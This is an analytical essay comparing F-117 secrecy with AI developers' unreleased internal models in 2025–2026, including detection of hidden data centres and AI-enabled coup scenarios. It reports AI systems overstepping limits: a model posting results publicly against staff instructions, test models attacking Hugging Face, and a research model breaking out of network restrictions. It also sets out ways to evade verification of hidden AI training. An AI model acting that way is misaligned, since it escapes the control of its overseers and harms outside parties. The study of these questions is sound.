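### Secrets that nobody can count

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets: PRISM, a scandal over false forensic evidence at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Hagen points out that nobody can say what share of all secrets these represent, because secrets that are still being kept can't be counted.

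The error could be large. Suppose a government starts 100 secret programs, and ten become public within six years while the other 90 never do. A historian who knew only about the ten might conclude that secrets rarely last longer than six years. Grimes's method assumes that a secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, but in this example the true chance was 10 percent, so its estimate of the yearly risk would be more than six times too high. The same correction would reduce the F-117's yearly risk from 5 percent to less than 1 percent.

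Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his generous headcounts more than offset it. He argues that p is usually higher than his lowest estimate, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. But Watergate is on his list only because it came out.

His cases have other problems. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher M Dentith, notes that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the conspiracy he exposed. Researchers had also published the Tuskegee study in medical journals, so it was mainly a secret from the patients. Hagen is defending conspiracy theories against easy dismissal, but his point about the missing cases holds whatever one thinks of the theories.

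The comparison of the F-117 with other secrets has the same weakness. An accident or an enemy revealed the helicopter and the truth about the U-2. Officials chose to reveal Tacit Blue and GCHQ's discovery, both of which made their owners look clever. Governments have less reason to declassify programs that failed or broke the law. Very short-lived secrets may be missing too, because historians seldom write about a program exposed in its first month.

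A historian writing about secret aircraft in 1995 would have left out Tacit Blue, which had been in storage for ten years, and could not have known that anything was missing.

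## How long have AI developers used systems before disclosing them?

In the best-dated case so far, the AI developer Anthropic used a new model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, inside the company for 42 days before announcing it. The Air Force flew its F-117 squadron for 1,842 days before acknowledging it, about 44 times as long. The delay is harder to measure at other AI developers, because they publish the date they release a model but seldom the date their own staff began using it. Use by a company's own staff is called internal deployment, whether or not the company has announced or released the system.

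The table covers cases from 2025 and 2026, with the F-117 for comparison. "By" means the system was already running on that date and may have started much earlier.

| System | First known internal use | First known outside the developer | Official disclosure | Public release | From first use to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 | 26 October 1983, ready for war | Summer 1986, press reports of combat-ready aircraft | 10 November 1988 | Not applicable | 1,842 days |
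| OpenAI's Olympiad model | By July 2025 | Unknown | July 2025 | Unreleased when announced | Unknown |
| OpenAI's First Proof model | By 20 February 2026 | Unknown | By 20 February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | External testers, before 7 April; no firm date for a leak | 7 April 2026 | None; selected partners only | 42 days |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | By 20 May 2026 | Its own post on GitHub, before 20 July | 20 May (a result); 20 July (internal deployment) | None identified | Unknown; probably two months or more for the deployment |
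| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By 1 August 2026 | No firm date | 1 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | Unknown |
| Research version of Claude (Anthropic) | By 10 August 2026 | Two outside experts, shortly before 10 August | 10 August 2026 | None identified | Unknown |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | About 1 September 2026 | Outside mathematicians, about 6 September | 8 September 2026 | None by 24 November 2026 | 7 days |

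### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, states that an early version became available to staff on 24 February. Signs during training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems before making it available. Some employees must therefore have been running the model before 24 February, so 42 days of use before disclosure is a minimum.

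In testing, Anthropic found that Mythos could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. An intelligence agency would have had good reason to hide such a capability, because each flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone repairs it. thezvi pointed out in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws itself. Instead, Anthropic announced the model and gave access to organizations that maintain important software, on the condition that they used it for cybersecurity. It withheld the model from everyone else, largely because attackers could have used it.

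Mythos was never as closely held as the F-117. Anthropic gave it to outside testers, including government organizations, and included their results in the report of 7 April. In 1984, by contrast, the CIA's own weapons analysts had to apply for clearances to study American stealth aircraft.

### Three models at OpenAI

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models, which could work on a problem for very long periods without supervision, had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reported that when staff used the model, it took actions they did not want. OpenAI had suspended access, built new safeguards and then restored access several weeks before the post. Those steps take time, so the internal deployment had probably begun by May. If so, it stayed undisclosed for longer than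 Mythos did, although the public already knew that the model existed.

OpenAI first named Astra on 1 August, when its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited ten results to an internal version of its "next major model." The company has given no date for the model's first internal use. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might have reached the highest risk level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules, and that OpenAI was pausing some internal work with the model. The company had reached that conclusion only the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release. The release began on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), 33 days after OpenAI first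 named the model.

The third model has the shortest lag. OpenAI wrote in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it had been training a new model since 28 August and had started it on famous unsolved problems on 1 September. By 5 September the model had produced a proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced this on 8 September and called the model "significantly more capable" than Astra, which it had released five days earlier. *Path to Astra* had already mentioned a large training run that restarted on 28 August. This was probably the same run, though OpenAI did not connect the two.

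Unlike the F-117, the mathematics model had no clear line between testing and service. OpenAI was still training it while a group of about 10,000 copies worked on the fluid problem, and replaced it with a better-trained version partway through. A developer can start using a model within days of starting to train it, so the date of "first internal use" depends partly on how the term is defined.

### Are six weeks short?

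These periods of secrecy are short by the standards of aircraft, but AI models go out of date much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, according to the Vietnamese news article *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*. Mythos was undisclosed for half as long as the 84 days between those releases. The F-117 was secret for about 88 percent of the time between its entry into service and the first flight of the next American stealth aircraft, the B-2. Relative to these intervals, the F-117's secrecy lasted less than twice as long as that of Mythos, although it lasted 44 times as long in calendar time. The comparison is crude, since the B-2 was a new design and Fable 5.1 was probably an update, judging by its number.

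In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) argues that as progress speeds up, the same number of weeks between a developer's internal and public models represents a larger difference in ability. He also expects the number of weeks to grow, because a public release requires safeguards against misuse, a user interface, agreements with cloud companies and legal work, none of which helps a developer build its next model.

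The table cannot include systems that nobody has disclosed, a bias it shares with any list of secret aircraft. If a developer had been secretly using a powerful model since 2024, the table would look the same. The entries also depend on what companies choose to publish. For example, the 42-day figure is available only because Anthropic published the date of first internal use.

### Announcing the result and keeping the model

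Most of the systems in the table were unreleased when the public learned of them, but their developers were open about having them and announced what the systems had done.

This practice goes back at least to July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The blog post *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* noted that the company gave few details and that the result needed independent checking. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* shared an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* credited an "unreleased research version of Claude" with progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two outside experts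 had examined the paper on short notice.

thezvi called Mythos the first model since GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, that a developer initially kept from all public use. He was presumably thinking of finished products, since these research models were also unavailable.

An announcement of this kind reveals that the capability exists and roughly how strong it is, but not how to build it. Brown tried to make the same distinction for stealth in 1980. The AI companies disclosed more than he did by also confirming that a working system existed.

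The system's performance is harder to classify. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind the fluid proof, covering 372 families of mathematical results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Many came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anyone could therefore confirm that those proofs were correct without access to the model, but nobody could check a stealth aircraft's performance this way.

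But a correct proof doesn't show how easily the model found it. OpenAI said nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single copy of the model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI released the model and others could repeat the work. The company published estimates of the computing power used but did not release its prompts, as its advisory panel had recommended.

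A developer can also disclose a system's successes before its failures. When OpenAI announced Astra's ten results in August, it put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices. Willison (2026), in a blog post that shares the announcement's title, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. In October, OpenAI published statistics on the number of problems attempted. A rival reading only the August announcement would have learned that Astra could produce such results, but not how often it succeeded.

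OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was "working to responsibly release" the model. Seven weeks later, the model was still unreleased, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The gap between announcement and release was therefore at least 77 days, compared with 7 days between first use and announcement. Mills also reported a debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic about whether to reserve their best models for internal use. Such a policy could keep a model from the public for years, but it would not hide the model if the company kept announcing its results.

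Patel's title calls these models "secret," but the developers had announced several of them, and his proposal is about withholding models from the public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a newly trained model to help build a better one. Patel would also require the model to be available to the public during that time. Under his rule, a developer could still use an unreleased model for other work but could no longer build several generations in private.

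### Leaks, traces and rumors

Staff told OpenAI's long-horizon model to report the results of an experiment only inside the company, but it also posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but people competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI did not say whether the competitors knew that an unreleased model had written it, so the post may have revealed a useful method without revealing that the model existed.

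Preparations for a release also leave traces. The Vietnamese article described several from October and November 2026. Some customers of OpenAI's programming tool saw an unannounced "gpt-6.2-astra" on their usage pages, and a screenshot from one account showed it handling 19.8 percent of a week's requests. If the screenshot was genuine, customers were using an undisclosed system without having chosen it. A hidden label on Anthropic's website mentioned "Mythos 5.5" and was gone the next day. Neither company had confirmed any of this, and a supposed test file from the next Mythos turned out to be fake. Like readers of stories about the "F-19," readers of these reports had difficulty telling which details were true.

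Employees also disclose information. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills about unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis under his own name on his personal website and credited Claude with much of the work. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that he had written to Amodei five days earlier to ask about going public. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the company had approved. Sutherland checked the Lean code on his own computer and said it held up.

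Alpöge had already been the subject of a rumor. He and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, made a breakthrough on a problem about fluids on 15 August, after almost a year of work using publicly available AI tools. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes how word of it spread among mathematicians and reached OpenAI. OpenAI started its own attempt on 1 September, 17 days after the breakthrough, having heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million.

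The rumor was wrong. Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem that carried no prize. The rumor still led a rival to point its best model at the right area of mathematics and publish within a week. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into its tools. OpenAI denied looking at their work but could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of the tools had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the dispute as a question of whether researchers could trust AI companies with unpublished discoveries.

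### What the incidents of 2026 exposed

The F-117's worst breach of secrecy was a crash outside the closed ranges. An AI system can be exposed in a similar way if it accidentally reaches someone else's computer. The owner may notice and, unlike an airman or an employee, has not agreed to keep the secret.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, copies of OpenAI models under test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it had anything to disclose. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own models had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report on the incident that August. Its responsibility became public later in July, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Mills counted the breach among the events that had drawn attention to unreleased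 models. By 18 August, OpenAI was citing it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as a reason to strengthen its safeguards throughout training.

Two other incidents took much longer to come out. In June an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government received a report about three months later, in September. Google confirmed a May incident about four months later, in September, after the press had reported it.

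Both lags are longer than the 42 days for Mythos. Developers seem to disclose their systems' achievements within days and their accidents within months, unless a victim or a reporter reveals them first. OpenAI followed this pattern with its long-horizon model, announcing the model's success in May and its misbehavior in July. Some of the delay may be innocent, because a company needs time to find out what happened.

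OpenAI was faster in September, when a research model broke out of its network restrictions on the 20th and the company reported it within days, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In November it said the resulting pause in training and testing its most capable models had lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). OpenAI was already under much closer scrutiny after the Hugging Face affair, so its promptness may not be typical.

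## Could an AI capability be used for years without being admitted?

A government could probably use a narrow AI tool for five years without admitting it, as long as few people needed to know about it. A company would have much more trouble doing this with a general model, which can handle many kinds of work. The company could hide the model's use more easily than the Air Force hid the F-117, but its rivals would probably have a model as good within months.

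### Use that nobody outside can see

F-117 pilots had to take off to practice, but an AI model can write software or sort through intercepted messages without anything visible happening outside the building. The model's owner can then present the results as the work of its staff. Governments and the public generally know little about how developers use their models internally, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

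Developers have kept models to themselves for longer than the 42 days of Claude Mythos Preview. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, collected the little public evidence. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates people's voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

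These delays show that a company can have a strong model for six months or more before telling the public, but not that the companies were trying to keep a secret. OpenAI used some of the time before Voice Engine came out for safety research.

A model that acts on its own is harder to hide, because it can reach other people's computers, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. An owner who cared mainly about secrecy could cut it off from the internet, but this would make it less useful.

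Sudden progress could also reveal a hidden model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a country is obeying a ban on certain AI research. One is to test a developer's known models for improvements that its declared research can't explain. Someone could apply the same test to a company that was secretly using a better model to design its products. But so many things improve AI models that the result would rarely be conclusive.

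### Buildings and chips

Training a leading model takes a very large building. The research institute Epoch AI maps American data centers from satellite images and building permits. TechSpot reported that Epoch's entry for Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, put construction costs at $18 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using such images as an independent check alongside other monitoring tools.

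But an analyst looking at a satellite picture of a data center, like one looking at a picture of the hangars at Tonopah, can estimate the size of the operation without learning what is inside. Epoch AI admits that it may not know who uses a site even after a perfect analysis, according to 404 Media. A company can therefore train a secret model in a building that everyone knows about, and only someone who isn't supposed to have the chips needs to hide the building.

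Most research on detection is about hidden buildings, and whether governments that had agreed to limit AI could catch one that cheated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how detection gets harder as sites get smaller. It measures each site by the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that could do the same work.

Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Removing that heat takes tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on many ordinary buildings, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container with no noticeable cooling outside. Searching for smaller sites also means checking more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, but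 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

According to a single open study, governments could find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if the owners did nothing to hide them. If the owners did try, even a site with 100,000 chips might escape notice, although hiding one that large would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than the study estimates.

Investigators can also trace AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI had done this for 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, though it had found the buildings that housed only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest too, which would leave about a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. The largest hidden site could hold roughly that many at most, and only if a single owner held every missing chip.

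*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers where a government might put 100,000 chips. Training under the sea is technically feasible, but large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely hard underwater. An old mine would be easier to work in, and an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easiest, since deliveries and staff would attract no attention. The claim about the industrial building seems to conflict with Koopmanschap and Barten's point about cooling equipment. Both could be right if the building were something like a smelter, which already uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat.

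The power supply is another clue. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much electricity, so a government might be able to run a secret site without drawing on the public grid.

A developer could also spread its training over many small sites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) consider this a growing problem for inspectors. They suggest also checking suppliers' records, because a data center needs many specialized components besides its chips.

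Research takes far fewer chips than training a leading model. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 came from work on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large model, so a secret research group would eventually need more chips to find out whether its ideas worked at that scale.

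### A weaker model as cover

The Air Force used the A-7 to explain why pilots, mechanics and fuel were going to Tonopah, and a developer could use an announced model to hide a secret one in the same way. Suppose it sells Model A and uses a better one, Model B, internally. It can attribute the engineers, the chips and the electricity bill to Model A. That explanation would hold up if someone checked it, because customers really are using Model A.

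This cover might last longer than the A-7 did. Flying the A-7 gave the F-117 unit away once the rest of the active Air Force had stopped using it, but a developer can replace Model A whenever it starts to look old, and could even use Model B to build the replacement.

An inspector might still catch the developer training Model B. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can detect training in a data center whose owner claims to be only running finished models for users. In the usual kind of training, many chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. Users' requests arrive at different times, so the power use from answering them is less regular.

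The method can catch a hidden model only if someone installs the meter, and a company that has not agreed to inspections can refuse. It is also designed to detect training. Once Model B is finished, running it is the same kind of work as running Model A, so the power readings might look much the same.

The bigger weakness of this cover is that, after the announcements of 2025 and 2026, anyone who follows AI can assume that each large developer has a better model than the ones it sells. A company can still hide how much better that model is.

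### Investors and customers

The F-117 had one customer, who could see the results in private, while AI developers need investors and paying users, who reward public announcements. A company that hid its best model would have to keep raising billions of dollars based on its second-best model.

Stix and colleagues think this incentive could weaken. If a model could do the work of a company's own researchers, who are its scarcest and most expensive staff, using it internally might be worth more than selling access to it. Withholding the model would also stop competitors from using it. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of systems internal, "possibly for the entirety of their service period." One company, Safe Superintelligence, has said its only product will be a safe superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan, it will probably never release the models it builds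 along the way.

A company like this could show investors the model privately, much as the Pentagon briefed selected members of Congress, but each briefing would let more people know about it. Larger companies get publicity more easily, by announcing the results of models they have not released.

The law has added only a little pressure to disclose AI capabilities. As of January 2026, most duties to disclose an AI system did not begin until the developer released it, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, so a company that withheld a model had less to report.

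### People who can leave

Members of the F-117 unit could go to prison for talking, while an AI researcher who talks may lose a job or face a lawsuit. Even then, a competitor may be willing to hire him. Harris and Harris (2025) argued in *America's Superintelligence Project* that the security culture at AI developers was weak.

Many of these researchers also have strong opinions about their work. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies publicly asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress. They did not reveal a secret model, but a company secretly using AI to build better AI would be relying on employees worried about that kind of research not to tell a reporter.

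Governments could encourage such people to come forward. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance the most capable AI systems. An intelligence service could keep track of many of them and notice if a few hundred stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

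Automation could make leaks less likely, because fewer people would need to know. With the highest leak rate that Grimes used in his study of conspiracies, a group of 2,500 people has a 90 percent chance of exposing a secret within five years. For a group of 50, the yearly rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.000245)^50 ≈ 0.0122

and the chance of exposure within five years would be

1 − e^(−0.0122 × 5) ≈ 0.06

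or about 6 percent. Grimes's numbers are unreliable, but the direction is right. Scher adds that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers, though governments could monitor them closely with fewer legal objections.

Even a small group can be vulnerable to spies. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes electronic spying cheap and floods the world with false information. If only 50 people knew about a capability, a foreign service would have good reason to spend heavily on recruiting one of them.

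### Rivals a few months behind

This is the condition AI developers most clearly fail to meet. The F-117 stayed unacknowledged for about five years, and decades passed before any other country had a stealth aircraft in service. A lead in AI is usually much shorter.

Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of how capable language models are. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since February 2024 the leading model has changed 17 times, and the median model has led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The F-117 stayed secret for about 37 times as long as that seven-week median.

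Seven weeks probably understates a developer's real lead, because a model also loses first place when its own maker releases a better one, and the index leaves out models that nobody outside the company has tested. Measuring how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones avoids the first problem. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap in ability about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

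Any time a developer has a model before release has to be added to these lags. If a developer used a model for 42 days before announcing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and open-weight models matched it four months later, the developer's advantage over them would last about five and a half months. The highest estimate is 18 months, for GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before release and which then led for a year. That is less than a third of the F-117's time in secret. The lead might have been longer if OpenAI had never released GPT-4, because the release showed rivals what was possible.

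A capability can stay secret after a rival matches it. GCHQ hid its discovery of public-key cryptography for two decades after other people had published the same idea, though by then the secret interested mainly historians. A developer could likewise use a model for five years without admitting it, but for most of that time the model would be no better than what anyone could download.

To hold an advantage for five years, the developer would have to keep replacing its secret model with a better one. With a lead of four months, it would need about 15 models in a row, and each would require new training runs and create new chances for someone to talk.

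A single method might stay secret longer than a general level of ability. IBM and the NSA kept their knowledge of differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years, partly because outsiders didn't know what to look for. If researchers can develop half of all new AI methods on a handful of chips, that work is hard to detect, but many other groups have enough chips to find the same methods.

### Would automated research lengthen the lead?

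Stix and colleagues expect automated research to favor whoever is ahead, because the best model would help its owner build the next one faster. This would widen the gap in ability, but whether it would also give the leader more time depends on what the rival can do.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research. Count progress in months of work at the old speed. Over the next four months the leader makes eight months of progress and the rival makes four. The rival has now reached the point where its own AI doubles its speed. It is eight months of work behind the leader, but at its new speed it can do that work in

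8 / 2 = 4 months

The gap in ability has doubled, but the rival is still four months behind. Any speedup leaves that lag unchanged, as long as the rival goes through it four months after the leader.

The lead grows if the rival cannot follow. It may have too few chips, or it may have relied on the leader's published ideas and released models, which the leader now withholds. If the rival never speeds up at all, the lead in months is

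4 + (s − 1)t

where s is how many times faster the leader works and t is the number of months since the speedup began. At double speed, the leader would need 56 months to build a lead of 60. At ten times the speed, it would need just over six. A leader that far ahead could keep a secret advantage for years, though people would probably notice what it did with it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that this kind of lead could help senior officials in a government or an AI project seize power. The officials could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, persuasion and hacking. One route is for a single project to pull far ahead of the others. Another is for a few people inside the leading project to control who can use its best system. Those people would have to hide what they were doing from their colleagues, but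 only until the coup.

*What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Davidson, gives an estimated 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, or about 0.35 percent a year if the risk is constant. The estimate includes coups that rely on AI systems loyal to one leader rather than on exclusive access. It is a judgment about events that have never happened, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their best systems with several groups, which would also make a capability harder to keep secret.

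*AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, describes a leading American company called OpenBrain that keeps its best models for its own research and sells weaker ones. Even in the scenario, the secrecy doesn't last long, because China steals one of the models and an insider later leaks a memo about another to the press.

### What a thief would get

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a separate forecast written for the scenario, covers the risk of theft. It distinguishes the security of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from the security of the methods used to create it.

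China needed two decades to develop its own stealth fighter, despite stealing a lot of American data. But someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only suitable chips and software to run it. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Stolen methods take more work to use, but an employee can remember some of them and use them at a new job.

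Spies also have ways into data centers that they did not have into Tonopah, where the Air Force never had to share a hangar. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) points out that American and Chinese companies sometimes rent space in the same building, where a spy could plant a device near a rival's servers.

A determined government can close many of these gaps. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites designed to protect models from the most capable foreign governments, partly with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. RAND says these sites can be built today with proven technology. They are meant to run finished models for national security work, so they suit a government with a secret tool better than a company that must train a new model every few months.

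Someone who stole an AI model would have no reason to announce it. The public might never hear of the model, and its owner might keep guarding it, unaware that a rival was already using it.

### Using it without getting caught

A company that uses a hidden model for research or analysis exposes very little. A government that uses one to break into foreign computers takes a bigger risk, because the victim may find the intruder's code. But the code would not necessarily show whether a person or a model wrote it. If the victim repaired the flaw that let the intruder in, the government would still have the model, which might find another flaw.

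An AI hacking tool is therefore closer to codebreaking than to the F-117, whose wreckage could have revealed a great deal. The tool's owner would still need to use it sparingly, because if a country suddenly used hundreds of unknown flaws in a month, its targets would wonder how a human team could have found so many.

AI in a weapon is easier to capture, because drones and missiles crash in enemy territory. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to see it before a crash. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons faces severe political obstacles. Such regulation would presumably require governments to let foreigners examine their newest weapons.

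### Three cases

The table applies the seven conditions to a company with a general model, a government with a narrow military or hacking tool, and a government with a large training project. The last row gives rough judgments of the chance that a capability stays unacknowledged for five years and still gives its owner an advantage at the end.

| | Company hiding a general model | Government hiding a narrow tool | Government hiding a large training project |
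|---|---|---|---|
| Practice leaves little trace | Yes, unless the model can reach the internet | Yes | Mostly, but training uses a lot of power |
| Few controlled sites | Partly; it may rent or share them | Yes; a few racks of chips may be enough | Difficult above about 10,000 chips |
| True but incomplete cover | Yes, the models it sells | Yes, ordinary government computing | Possibly, a commercial data center |
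| One customer, no publicity | No | Yes | Yes, but with many suppliers |
| Legally enforceable | Weakly | Yes | Yes, but for thousands of people |
| Few rivals close | No | Depends on the tool | No, unless rivals have stopped |
| Not used where use would expose it | Mostly | With restraint | Yes, until the model is put to use |
| Chance of five useful years in secret | About 1% | About 60% | About 5% |

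The company's chances are much better over a shorter period. It might have a 10 percent chance of hiding a leading model for a year while its staff used it regularly. It would have to go that year without announcing the model's achievements, and the largest developers have rarely held back such announcements for more than a few months.

A government with a narrow tool can avoid most of these problems. It could download an open-weight model and train it further on its own data, such as recordings of foreign submarines. A hundred chips in an existing government building might be enough to run it. Rivals could download the same model, but they would not have the recordings. Every few months the government could switch to a newer open-weight model without changing anything an outsider could see.

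It would also have a strong reason to stay silent, because a rival that learned of the tool might change how its submarines sounded or repair the flaws in its software. Under Green and Long's theory, a state does better to hide a capability that a rival can counter quickly. The main danger would be a leak by an insider like Edward Snowden, and the 60 percent figure mostly reflects that risk.

A large training project is difficult to hide because size is the point of it. Epoch AI estimated that an American national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. If a government secretly gathered all of the million or so missing chips, the same run would take

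2 × 10²⁹ / (10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁸ seconds

or about 16 years. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would need about 160 years. In four months, it could train a model about as large as the biggest that existed when Epoch AI made its estimate. That would be a serious capability, but a government that worked in the open could soon build a much better one. Newer chips would shorten these times, but they would help the open project just as much.

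A government could instead build the data center in full view, call it commercial, and hide what it was training there. That is closer to what the Air Force did at Tonopah. Foreign analysts would know how many chips the building could hold but would have to guess what the chips were used for.

An international ban on advanced AI research would improve a hidden project's chances of staying ahead. Scher guesses that worldwide research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its level before the ban, so a government that cheated would have few rivals. Inspectors would also be looking for its site, and finding it would be enough to prove a violation. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, so a site small enough to hide would become more useful every year.
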